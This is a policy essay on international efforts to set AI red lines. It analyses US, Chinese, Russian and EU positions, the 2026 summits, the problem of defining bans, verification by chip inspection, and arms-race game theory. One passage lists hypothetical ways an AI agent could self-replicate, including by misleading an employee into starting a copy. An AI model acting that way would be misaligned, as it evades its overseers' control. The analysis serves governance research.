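He was probably reacting to two other things. *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that many speakers in the debate wanted formal controls on military AI. The next day, the UN was also due to launch a scientific panel of 40 experts and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum where all member states can discuss AI. Neither body can regulate anything. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, called it "a misrepresentation" to say that the UN was getting into regulation, according to NBC News' *U.S. rejects international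 AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*. The United States was therefore rejecting bodies that could not have directly reduced any company's revenue.

No American officials spoke at AI Safety Connect, an event held that week to discuss what global red lines should look like, according to Axios' *The world pushes ahead on AI safety*. Officials from Finland, Singapore and India did, as did staff of the Chinese and Canadian AI safety institutes.

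### The grounds Kratsios gave

Kratsios repeated the refusal in February 2026 at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, shortly before an expected leaders' statement on how to handle AI (AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026)). His speech there was longer and more commercial than the one in New York (Kratsios (2026), *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). The table sorts his statements from both speeches.

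| Ground | Security Council, September 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Economic | Broad over-regulation "stifles innovation" | Central control would hold back adoption, and a focus on safety "inhibits a competitive ecosystem" |
| Sovereignty | Progress depends on the "independence and sovereignty of nations" | Joining international efforts may sacrifice "national self-determination" |
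| Fear of tyranny | Over-regulation makes it likelier that rulers use AI for "tyranny and conquest" | Bureaucratic management in the name of safety makes "tyrannical control" likelier |
| Doubt about the danger | Concern about "so-called existential risk" is an ideological fixation | Policy should not concentrate on "speculative risks" |
| Exports | Allies should build on American technology | New American financing will help developing countries buy it |

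He gave economic reasons on both occasions. In New Delhi he boasted that the four largest American AI companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion on infrastructure that year, and compared AI to nuclear power, which in his view fear had held back for decades. But he also complained that a focus on safety "entrenches incumbents". The largest American developers are the incumbents, so this complaint suggests that protecting them was not his only aim.

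His economic argument is about regulation in general, and it doesn't apply well to some of the Call's examples. He said that the public would not trust AI without rules that safeguard the public interest, and that rules for particular uses and sectors were the best way to encourage adoption. A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons is a rule for a particular use and would not slow the adoption of chatbots, so by his own standards he should have little objection to its content. He would still object to the UN adopting it, because he also said that governance of AI "must be local".

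### Refusing the institution

A government can refuse a prohibition that would cost it nothing because it rejects the institution that would adopt it. Similarly, a family of non-smokers may agree that nobody should smoke in their house and still refuse to let the neighbours' committee pass a rule about it. Showing them that the rule would cost them nothing would not change their minds, because they object to the committee. If a government refuses for this kind of reason, the premise about resistance holds in a sense, since the government did resist, but the premise about cost does not, and the economic explanation fails.

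The American government did not reject international cooperation as such, but it seems to prefer arrangements that it leads. On 23 September, the day before Kratsios spoke, Donald Trump told the General Assembly that the White House would pioneer an AI system to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, and said he hoped the UN could play "a constructive role". He proposed no limit on AI itself, but he was willing to involve the UN in enforcing a prohibition. The State Department told NBC News that the United States would advocate approaches to international AI governance that promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the United States persuaded 34 other countries to sign a joint statement on a pro-growth approach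 to AI.

A defender of the economic explanation could reasonably reply that the administration may dislike the UN because it expects to make more money without it. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power* describes the American strategy as setting standards in practice by getting other countries to adopt American chips, models and software. If everyone builds on American technology, American companies earn the revenue and nobody needs a UN standard. A UN body in which China has influence could obstruct that strategy. On this view, Kratsios's talk of sovereignty is mostly an argument for exports, and he did spend much of the New Delhi speech advertising them.

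The economic explanation fits almost any refusal, because any government that dislikes an institution can expect some economic benefit from avoiding it. It remains only a possibility unless its predictions differ from those of distrust of the UN alone. The table gives three cases in which they do.

| Case | If expected losses decide | If the institution decides | What the United States did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
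| A UN prohibition that costs companies nothing | Accepts | Refuses | Voted against human control over nuclear command systems |
| A costly restriction that Washington imposes itself | Refuses | Accepts | Suspended Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026 |
| A costly restriction agreed with China alone | Refuses | Accepts | No such agreement so far |

The nuclear vote is the weaker evidence, because nuclear states have military reasons to keep command systems out of UN debates. The administration could also have feared that one prohibition that cost nothing would lead to expensive ones.

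The suspension of Fable 5 is stronger evidence because it came during a campaign to sell American AI abroad. Tanner and colleagues report that countries in Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on technology supply chains, later sought reassurance that they would keep access to American models. So the administration accepted a commercial cost for safety when it made the decision itself. It lifted the restrictions within weeks, though, and might not have tolerated a permanent loss.

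The United States was absent when the UN launched the Global Dialogue, but Microsoft and Meta took part, according to CSIS. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, talked about helping poorer countries catch up, while Meta sided with the White House and recommended the administration's AI plan to other countries. Still, if the administration had stayed away to protect American industry, Microsoft at least would probably have stayed away too.

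The history of the American position is limited evidence of whether the United States refused for economic reasons. The country endorsed the OECD's AI principles in 2019, during Trump's first term, and sponsored a General Assembly resolution on AI in 2024, under Joe Biden. The Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington, noted that Kratsios sounded very different from the American delegation that had hosted a Security Council debate on AI less than a year before. AI companies were already extremely valuable in 2024, which suggests that the new administration's politics changed the position. But the money at stake also grew enormously between 2019 and 2025, and the 2019 principles were not binding.

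A case outside AI supports the same conclusion as Fable 5. In July 2025 the administration announced that it would leave UNESCO, citing the organisation's social and cultural causes and its admission of Palestine. No AI revenue depended on that decision. A government that leaves UN bodies for such reasons could reject another one without a commercial motive.

A government memo estimating the exports that American companies would lose to a particular red line would be better evidence for the economic explanation, as would a record of developers asking officials to refuse that red line. Diplomats could also test the explanation by offering the United States a treaty with a fixed list of prohibitions that cost little to follow and that no majority could extend. The administration should find this treaty more acceptable if it mainly feared costly rules later on, but the fixed list should make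 little difference if it objects to the UN deciding at all. On current evidence, distrust of the UN explains more of what the administration did, although its hopes for American exports are clearly part of the reason for that distrust.

### China, Russia and the European Union

A valuable AI industry was not enough to make a government refuse, since China has one and did not refuse. Its vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, told the same Security Council meeting that the UN should play the central role in governing AI. He also said that AI should remain under human control and that countries should prevent autonomous weapons that operate without human intervention, which is close to one of the Call's examples. He did not mention mass surveillance, where China would have more to lose.

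Chinese support had an economic side too. Ma attacked countries that put "high fences around a small yard", which CSIS takes as a clear reference to American export controls that keep advanced chips from Chinese companies. A global system built on non-discrimination might weaken those controls. China also risked little by supporting such a system while the United States was certain to object. By July 2026 China was building its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization, and 29 countries had signed the founding agreement. Experts at a private discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues thought the organisation was more about appearances than clear commitments.

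Russia came closer than the United States to rejecting red lines as such. Its delegate told the Security Council that the emerging rules were "dangerous and harmful" because they divide uses of AI into good and bad, and he asked who would decide which was which. Every red line makes such a division. He expected a small group of mostly Western states to decide, and for the same reason he opposed handling the subject there, preferring UN bodies that include every country. His objection was to who would draw the lines, and cost is a poor explanation for it because Russia has no frontier developer whose sales a red line would reduce.

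The European Union was friendlier. Roberto Viola, who heads the European Commission's department for digital policy, spoke for it at the Global Dialogue's first session, in Geneva in July 2026. He stressed the need for independent scientific evidence and warned against a race to the bottom. The EU already bans some of what the Call would ban, so a treaty would cost European companies less than companies elsewhere.

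Costs did influence European law that year. The EU postponed the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months, as part of a package meant to reduce the burden on business. But the same package added bans on using AI to generate intimate images and child sexual abuse material, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). European legislators were evidently more worried about the cost of compliance duties than the cost of bans, which favours a short treaty of bans over one with licences and audits.

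### Whether safety rules could restrict access

Developing countries had a different economic worry. Few have AI companies to protect, but they want to use the technology and fear that rich countries will keep it from them. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation helped negotiate the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement on digital cooperation. She told the podcaster Mark Leon Goldberg that some developing countries reacted to talk of AI safety by asking, "Are you framing safety as a way to prevent access?" They were thinking of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which five states kept their nuclear weapons while the other members promised never to acquire any. Exporters later restricted much of the related technology.

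The inequality behind this worry is large. Algeria's foreign minister told the Security Council that Africa has 18% of the world's people but 1% of global capacity to store and process data. Somalia's president warned of "digital colonialism", according to the United Nations' *Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It*. Kratsios appealed to the same fear in New Delhi when he said that safety-focused policies isolate developing countries from the AI economy.

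The fear may apply to some of the Call's red lines but not to others. A ban on letting AI launch missiles would not hurt a farmer in Kenya. But a broad reading of the red lines on AI help with weapons or on shutting AI down could force developers to stop publishing free models, and a free model that runs on a local computer may be the only good one she can afford. If developers also had to spend heavily on proving compliance, they might raise prices or skip small markets.

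Several developing countries nevertheless endorsed specific prohibitions in the Security Council, as did richer ones such as Portugal, which supported a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons. Pakistan's defence minister said that states should prohibit AI applications without meaningful human control. Sierra Leone's foreign minister asked for an outright ban on using certain AI tools against civilians, and Panama rejected autonomous systems that make lethal decisions. So the worry about access did not turn these countries against red lines, but had more effect on their priorities. In the more than 1,500 written submissions sent before the Geneva meeting, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help with computers, skills and institutions) first. Most other groups put safety first. Dwan thinks that governments have lately moved closer together on safety.

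### What governments discussed in 2026

The Call's organisers had hoped for a General Assembly resolution or a ministerial statement on red lines by the end of 2026. Governments met about AI several times that year, and the table shows how close each meeting came to one of the Call's examples.

| Meeting | Nearest approach to a red line | Form it took |
| --- | --- | --- |
| G7 summit, Évian, June | Action against AI-generated child sexual abuse material | Leaders' declaration |
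| Global Dialogue, Geneva, July | Controls on autonomous weapons | Appeal by the UN secretary-general |
| US–China talks, September and November | Human involvement in military decisions | Understanding without published terms |
| Paris meeting, November | A means of interrupting models | Voluntary declaration |
| AI safety summit, Barbados, November | An off switch for AI that a country buys | Remark by the host |

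The G7 leaders dealt with one subject that the Call's organisers added only after the launch. The rest of their discussion covered supply chains, infrastructure and sharing information about AI incidents. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta joined them for lunch and could easily have objected to red lines there, but none of the Call's original red lines seems to have been discussed.

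The Geneva Dialogue could not have ruled on the Call's military examples, because governments had excluded military uses of AI from its mandate. Its agenda covered AI's opportunities, the gap between rich and poor countries, trustworthy systems and human oversight. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, still called for controls on autonomous weapons. The United States sent Katie Strickland, an adviser from Kratsios's office, who emphasised adoption and economic growth. Tanner and colleagues list no prohibition among the Dialogue's results.

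The new scientific panel presented its first report in Geneva. One of its two chairs was Maria Ressa, who had announced the Call ten months earlier, so red lines had an unusually well-placed supporter. But the chairs decided against policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the panel's evidence. The Dialogue meets again in New York in May 2027.

The talks between the United States and China came closer to the Call's subject matter. In September 2026 the two delegations discussed AI during trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Later that month Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a regular dialogue about AI's risks and benefits, with a meeting due by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026), and on a channel for communicating about AI incidents.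 InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the two sides left open which incidents would justify using the channel and what each would have to tell the other.

Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, suggested that the dialogue might cover AI agents that nobody can control, and cyber or biological weapons reaching non-state groups (Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*). Three of the Call's behavioural examples concern much the same dangers. Bessent was talking about how to respond to such threats, not about forbidding developers to build the systems that cause them. Still, an administration that dismissed existential risk as an ideological fixation in 2025 was willing to discuss uncontrollable AI with its main commercial rival a year later, as long as the UN was not involved. These talks between the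 two governments also produced the understanding on human involvement in military decisions, reached in Shenzhen in November.

Bessent or his staff may also have helped keep the United States close to the Paris declaration of 9 November. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that the American treasury secretary joined the meeting with leaders from countries including Britain, Canada, Japan and Sierra Leone. They supported independent evaluations of models for weapons misuse and loss of control. The French government's announcement gave no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), and Japan's prime minister stressed that states could supervise models in different ways.

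### Guterres's request in Barbados

On 23 November 2026 the UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Guterres asked member states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", with independent oversight (The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026)). That set a target of November 2027, about eleven months after the Call's deadline. In their closing appeal, he and the hosts asked states only to "begin discussions" on such a framework, dpa-AFX reports.

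A risk management framework also differs from a set of red lines in that countries agree on how to test systems and report accidents, but each decides what to do about the results. Guterres said he did not want a single model for every country (WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026)). Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi* reports that the summit was never meant to produce a treaty or binding rules. It also gives a practical reason for building capacity first, because rich countries have about 500 teams that can respond to AI incidents and low-income countries have six.

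Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* found no evidence that Washington or Beijing had committed to anything. Military AI was again off the agenda, days after the weapons conference in Geneva had postponed a decision on binding rules. Guterres told the Security Council the next day that humans alone must decide on the use of nuclear weapons, and he blamed the AI race on "commercial interests and geopolitical rivalry" (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). He did not say which mattered more.

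Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, made the most concrete proposal of the summit. She said her government must have an emergency switch for any AI it buys, as a condition of the purchase. Her version of the termination principle doesn't need a treaty if the seller wants the contract enough to agree. A developer might decline to sell to a country as small as Barbados, but would find it harder to refuse a large group of buyers with the same condition.

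## Obstacles that remain if the prohibitions cost nothing

If the Call's red lines cost companies nothing, including lost sales and auditors' fees, no company would have a financial reason to object. Governments would still have to settle what each prohibition means, find a way to check on one another, trust their rivals and negotiate a text by the end of 2026.

### Whether the examples are red lines at all

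Soon after the launch, a critic on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, complained that the Call's eight examples hardly helped him understand its purpose. He thought a red line needs an identifiable threshold, and that crossing it should trigger drastic action. He found almost none of the examples clear by that standard. He also thought the world had already crossed several of the lines, since AI was already used for mass surveillance, many systems passed as human, and models arguably helped with weapons of mass destruction. He saw no natural place to draw a line on self-replication, because models keep getting better at the relevant tests.

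To make his point, he invented three red lines that would ban AI that threatens the jobs of a substantial part of the population, AI that communicates anything inaccurate, and AI that takes water from communities short of it. He thought all three were terrible policies, but he saw nothing in their form that distinguished them from the organisers' examples. He expected trouble later, when signatories discovered they had agreed to very different things.

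If he was right that the world had crossed some of the lines, agreement becomes harder even when nobody loses money. A government can fairly easily promise never to start using a technology, unless its police already use it and would have to give it up.

Segerie conceded that the behavioural examples have a grey area, but said a threshold can be arbitrary and still work. His example was a rule that a nuclear plant or an aircraft may have at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe per year. Regulators could have added or removed a zero, and he cared only that they had picked a number. A treaty could leave the technical definitions to a specialist body, which would update them as the science advanced.

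This reply works where there is something to measure. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is also arbitrary, but every car has a speedometer, whereas nobody has developed a way to measure "meaningful human control". Leaving the definitions to a specialist body also means governments sign before they know exactly what they are giving up. A government that guards its sovereignty might refuse for that reason alone.

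In December 2025, 76 experts from 16 countries tried to make the red lines more specific at the Athens Roundtable, a conference on AI and law held in London that year. They included staff of AI safety institutes and frontier developers. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* summarises the discussion. On manipulation, the participants could not easily say how much influence is "material", or how to prove that an AI system had caused a particular psychological harm, since the effects differ between people and often appear late. They also noted that developers already use AI to train AI, so any limit on self-improvement would be contentious.

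Participants suggested some remedies, including the uplift study, in which researchers compare how well people do a task alone, how well they do it with an AI system, and how well the system does it by itself. This at least produces a number on which negotiators could set a limit. For biological and chemical weapons, several participants wanted to avoid a new treaty and ask courts to apply the existing ones to AI, because a new text might turn out weaker.

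Governments often legislate without settling definitions first. Schwab and colleagues found that three-quarters of the binding instruments in the twenty jurisdictions they studied do not define general-purpose AI. The definitions are mostly in guidance and strategy documents, where precision matters least. Governments can therefore adopt a vague text, and vagueness may even help, because each can read the text in its own way. But the Call asked for red lines that governments could enforce, and they can't enforce a prohibition that each of them reads differently.

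### What counts as a copy

The red line on self-replication shows how much work a definition would take. A small firm might use an AI agent to run its website. The table lists things the agent might do, along with the two questions that determine whether the prohibition covers them.

| What happens | Is it a copy? | Did a person authorise it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic rises, and the hosting software starts a second instance of the agent | Yes | Yes, if switching on automatic scaling counts |
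| The agent sends its own weights to a server it has rented | Yes | No |
| The agent opens a second account with its developer and passes on its notes and instructions | Unclear, since the weights never move | No |
| The agent downloads a different open-weight model and gives it the same goals | Unclear, since the weights differ | No |
| The agent trains a smaller model on its own answers | Unclear, since the behaviour is similar but the weights differ | Only if the firm asked for it |
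| The agent misleads an employee about why it needs a second server, and she starts the copy | Yes | In form only |

Negotiators could define a copy as the same weights running somewhere else, which would be relatively easy to check because inspectors can compare files. But an agent could then hand its work to a different model without breaking the rule, and the firm could not stop that model by switching off the original. A definition based on goals would cover this case, but it might also cover an agent that passes an ordinary task to another program, and nobody can yet read a model's goals from its files.

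Authorisation is just as hard to define. In the first case, someone ticked a box months ago and has forgotten about it. In the last case, a person explicitly permitted something she did not understand. The participants in the Athens Roundtable worried about a related problem, that a capable model could persuade people to obtain access or resources on its behalf.

The prohibition also covers systems merely "capable" of replicating, and capability comes in degrees. Suppose replication takes five steps: getting money, renting a server, moving the weights, starting the copy and keeping it running. A model that succeeds at each step 60% of the time, independently, completes all five in about 8% of attempts. If it can try ten times, it has a 55% chance of succeeding at least once. Negotiators would have to decide whether such a model is capable, and could reasonably disagree.

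These problems seem solvable. Specialists could probably agree on a list of covered cases, a standard test and a pass mark, and revise them later. In 2025 Segerie thought that models could not yet replicate at full scale on the open internet, so there may still have been time to define the red line before anyone crossed it. But that work had hardly begun when the Call set its deadline.

### What an inspector could see

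*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describe how countries could check each other's compliance with an agreement on AI. Both reports focus on computer chips, because developing a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, which are much easier to find and count than algorithms or data.

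According to Baker and colleagues, an inspector has to establish that the owner of a data centre did the work it declared, that this work complied with the rules, that its chips did nothing else on a large scale, and that it has no hidden data centre. The table shows what inspectors could examine and what might go wrong.

| What inspectors examine | How they could do it | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
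| Where the chips are | Count them on site and leave cameras, or time how fast each chip answers distant servers | Smuggling, and chips that fake their location |
| Whether a large training run is under way | Compare the declared work with the chips' total capacity, and repeat samples of it | Both sides must trust the computers that repeat the work, and a cheat can spread training over many small sites |
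| What a model can do | Run agreed tests in a sealed part of a chip that releases only the result | States may be able to break the seal, and the tests are immature |
| How people use a finished model | Monitor every running copy | Inspectors have to know where every copy is |

Comparing a data centre's declared work with its capacity takes only simple arithmetic. A hypothetical data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. Its owner declares 7 million chip-hours of permitted work, and inspectors rerun random samples of that work to see whether they get the same results. That leaves 200,000 chip-hours unexplained each month. A forbidden training run that used all the chips for three months would need 21.6 million chip-hours, which would take nine years to accumulate from the unexplained time.

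The same 200,000 chip-hours would keep about 280 chips busy all month, which is enough to run many copies of a finished model. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for work that occupies thousands of chips for months, and they warn that small deployments could go undetected within the margin of error of some measurements.

They describe six sources of evidence, which they call layers. One consists of security features built into the chips. Two are external devices, one that intercepts data passing between chips and one that measures things like power use. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. These human sources are closest to being ready, and they too work best against large projects. A training run needs many employees, any of whom might talk, whereas a handful of loyal people can run a finished model in secret.

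A verification system is only about as strong as its weakest part. If inspectors had a 90% chance of catching a false declaration but a 20% chance of finding a hidden data centre, a cheat would build a hidden data centre.

Scher and Thiergart estimate that the vast majority of these methods need years of research before they are ready. They still think countries could probably verify many agreements even at short notice, because physical inspections can often replace missing technology. But inspections require governments to let foreigners into their data centres. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that rules can constrain how companies develop and deploy frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Such rules would help with some behavioural red lines, but much less with how an army or police force uses a model afterwards.

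### Why a ban on a use is harder to check

A limit on training applies to a physical quantity, the amount of computation, whereas a ban on a use depends on purpose, and the computation may be identical whether the purpose is legal or not. Face-matching software works the same way whether the police are looking for a missing child or for everyone who attended a demonstration.

A ban on autonomous weapons would be even harder to verify. A drone that waits for an operator's approval while inspectors are watching may need only a software update to attack without approval the next day. Even if the operator stays involved, inspectors have to judge whether he is making the decisions. An operator who approves 200 targets an hour has 18 seconds for each. The records will list 200 human decisions, even if he thought about none of them. Participants in the Athens Roundtable called this rubber-stamping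 and expected that it would always be difficult to detect.

The ban on AI launch authority would cost companies almost nothing, but it is among the hardest to check. Inspectors would have to examine the systems through which a president orders a nuclear strike, and no nuclear state is likely to show those to a rival. The ban on impersonation would affect ordinary businesses and is among the easiest to check, because an inspector can ring a company's telephone line and ask whether she is talking to a machine. A dishonest company might still recognise her number and give her a better-behaved bot, and she would miss covert operations entirely. The difference in how hard the bans are to check may help explain why governments have made more progress on impersonation than on nuclear weapons.

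The best reply is that countries have signed arms treaties they could not verify. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors, but most of the world has joined it. The Soviet Union joined too, and then ran an enormous secret biological weapons programme. The lack of verification didn't prevent the agreement, but it made it worth much less. The Call's signatories asked for verifiable red lines to avoid such an outcome. Segerie thinks it would already help tremendously to have a body that could inspect AI companies as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites. It probably would, but those inspections would not cover the governments that launch missiles.

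### Two rivals and no money

Verification matters because of rivalry. In the table's example, two states could each give AI a larger role in their armed forces. The numbers measure only how secure each state is, and higher is better. Nobody in the example earns or loses money.

| | B restrains itself | B builds in secret |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A restrains itself | A 3, B 3 | A 0, B 4 |
| A builds in secret | A 4, B 0 | A 1, B 1 |

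Both states prefer mutual restraint, which gives each 3, to an arms race, which gives each 1. But if B keeps its promise, A gets 4 by cheating and only 3 by keeping its own. If B cheats, A gets 1 by cheating too and 0 by keeping its promise. A therefore does better by cheating whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Since neither can detect the other's cheating, they end up in the arms race.

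At a summit on military AI in Spain in February 2026, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a prisoner's dilemma because they wanted responsible restrictions but did not want to limit themselves in comparison with their adversaries. Only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed the summit's declaration, according to Asia Financial's *China, US Opt Out of Global Pledge on AI Use*. The United States and China declined to sign, even though the declaration was not binding and put no product off limits. Delegates also cited strained relations between the United States and its European allies as a reason for hesitation.

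Inspectors can change the result. Suppose they catch a cheat with probability *p*, and the other state then builds too, so that both get 1. The expected result of cheating is 4 × (1 − *p*) + 1 × *p*, or 4 − 3*p*. Keeping the promise gives 3, so cheating is the worse choice once *p* is above one third. With the 20% chance of finding a hidden data centre, cheating would still give an expected 3.4, so a state would build one anyway.

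The dilemma does not fit every red line. Suppose the system also endangers its owner, for example because it might launch missiles by mistake or escape its developer's control. Building it alone might then be worth 2 instead of 4. Each state would prefer to keep its promise if it expected the other to do the same, so the only remaining obstacle would be mistrust. If A thinks B will restrain itself with probability *q*, A can expect 3*q* from restraint and 1 + *q* from building, so restraint is better for A if it is more than 50% confident in B.

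The campaign's organisers rely on this second kind of situation. On their website (*Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l’IA* in French), they argue that even rival governments share an interest in avoiding disasters that would cross their borders. There is some support for this. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) describes how leading scientists from China and the West agreed on red lines in Beijing, although they were not responsible for any armies. The American and Chinese presidents have also affirmed that humans should control nuclear launches. The first table describes autonomous weapons better, because an army that is alone in using them may well gain an advantage.

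### Consensus and missing sponsors

Even states that want an agreement can fail to get one because of the rules they negotiate under. At the Geneva weapons conference in November 2026, Russia used the consensus rule to block a commitment to negotiate, although most countries wanted one in the final text. The UN General Assembly can outvote a lone opponent, but its resolutions on subjects like this are not binding.

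Supporters can also negotiate a treaty among themselves, as governments opposed to landmines did. In October 1996 Canada invited other governments to sign a complete ban by the end of the following year. Austria supplied a draft, and negotiators could settle disagreements by vote. In December 1997, 122 states signed the Mine Ban Treaty, which entered into force in March 1999.

The Call allowed about 15 months from its launch to its deadline, slightly longer than the landmine treaty took after Canada issued its invitation, so the timetable was not absurd. But campaigners had already worked for years before that invitation, and the treaty dealt with one well-defined object. The United States, Russia and China also did not join. A landmine ban can do a lot of good without them, because other countries still clear their mines and stop using new ones. A red line on self-replicating AI would do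 much less good without the United States and China, where most of the frontier developers are.

The Call also lacked a government to convene treaty negotiations, as Canada did for the 1997 landmine ban. No government appears to have published a draft treaty covering the Call's example red lines, though one could have circulated a text privately. Private groups, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have drafted treaties on advanced AI, but they cannot convene negotiations between governments.

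The closest thing to a group of sponsors appeared on 21 September 2026, when the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a statement that 22 political leaders endorsed. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) lists the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia and South Africa among them, but not those of the United States, China, Britain or France. The leaders asked for mandatory testing before release, and for UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards and bring governments together when a model crosses a defined capability threshold. They did not say what the thresholds should be. The statement came a year after the Call and about three months before its deadline.

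Negotiations on autonomous weapons had more definite sponsors. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed them before the Geneva conference, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, admitted afterwards that "diplomats are very slow." The talks had run for over a decade, so a lack of sponsors or time cannot fully explain why they have not produced a treaty.

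António Guterres was the most prominent supporter of limits on AI, but he leaves office at the end of 2026. His successor will inherit his call for nations to establish AI safeguards within a year (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026). The legal work was also at an early stage. In September 2026, *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) was still urging international efforts to regulate AI.

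Segerie has admitted that he misjudged how long such efforts take. Some of his colleagues thought they could finish the Call within ten days of the French AI summit in February 2025. The 180-word text took them about seven months and named no specific red line.

By December 2025, many sympathetic experts no longer expected a treaty soon. Participants in the Athens Roundtable broadly agreed that governments would make more progress through small steps, such as writing red lines into purchasing contracts or adapting model laws. The Future Society, which organised the meeting, had helped launch the Call only ten weeks earlier. However, lack of time would be a poor excuse for failing to achieve the more modest result the organisers hoped for in 2026. A General Assembly resolution that merely welcomed some red lines needed no inspectors, treaty text or consensus.

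### Trade secrets and other economic roots

A defender of the economic explanation can object that some of these obstacles, most clearly verification, are about money. An inspector who examines a training run may see the model's weights and training methods, which are a frontier developer's most valuable property. Participants in the Athens Roundtable expected companies to cite trade secrecy to resist demands for transparency. The imaginary foundation could easily repay a company for auditors, but a stolen model might cost billions.

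This objection is right about inspections of companies, and it partly explains why verification is so undeveloped. Better technology would weaken the objection, because if inspectors could run their tests in a sealed part of a chip, they would learn only whether the model had passed. Baker and colleagues say that past negotiators worried mainly about leaks that would endanger national security, and less about trade secrets. They add that the United States, which bans sales of advanced chips to over a dozen countries, might let American companies sell more of them if it could verify how buyers used them.

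Rivalry also has economic causes. Baker and colleagues note that technology lobbyists appear to have turned the US Congress against regulation by arguing that strict safety rules would give China the lead. If so, companies helped create the fear that now makes restraint look dangerous. Participants in the Athens Roundtable warned that some governments might also resist limits on AI in their power grids or water systems because adopting AI slowly would reduce their economic growth.

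But the objection does not apply to every obstacle. Money has little to do with whether an operator really thought about a target, or with Russia's power to weaken a text that needs consensus. A larger cheque from the foundation would not solve the problem of the two rivals either. Even if it insured OpenAI against the theft of every secret it has, the American government would still hesitate to let Chinese inspectors examine chips that might also be used for military work.
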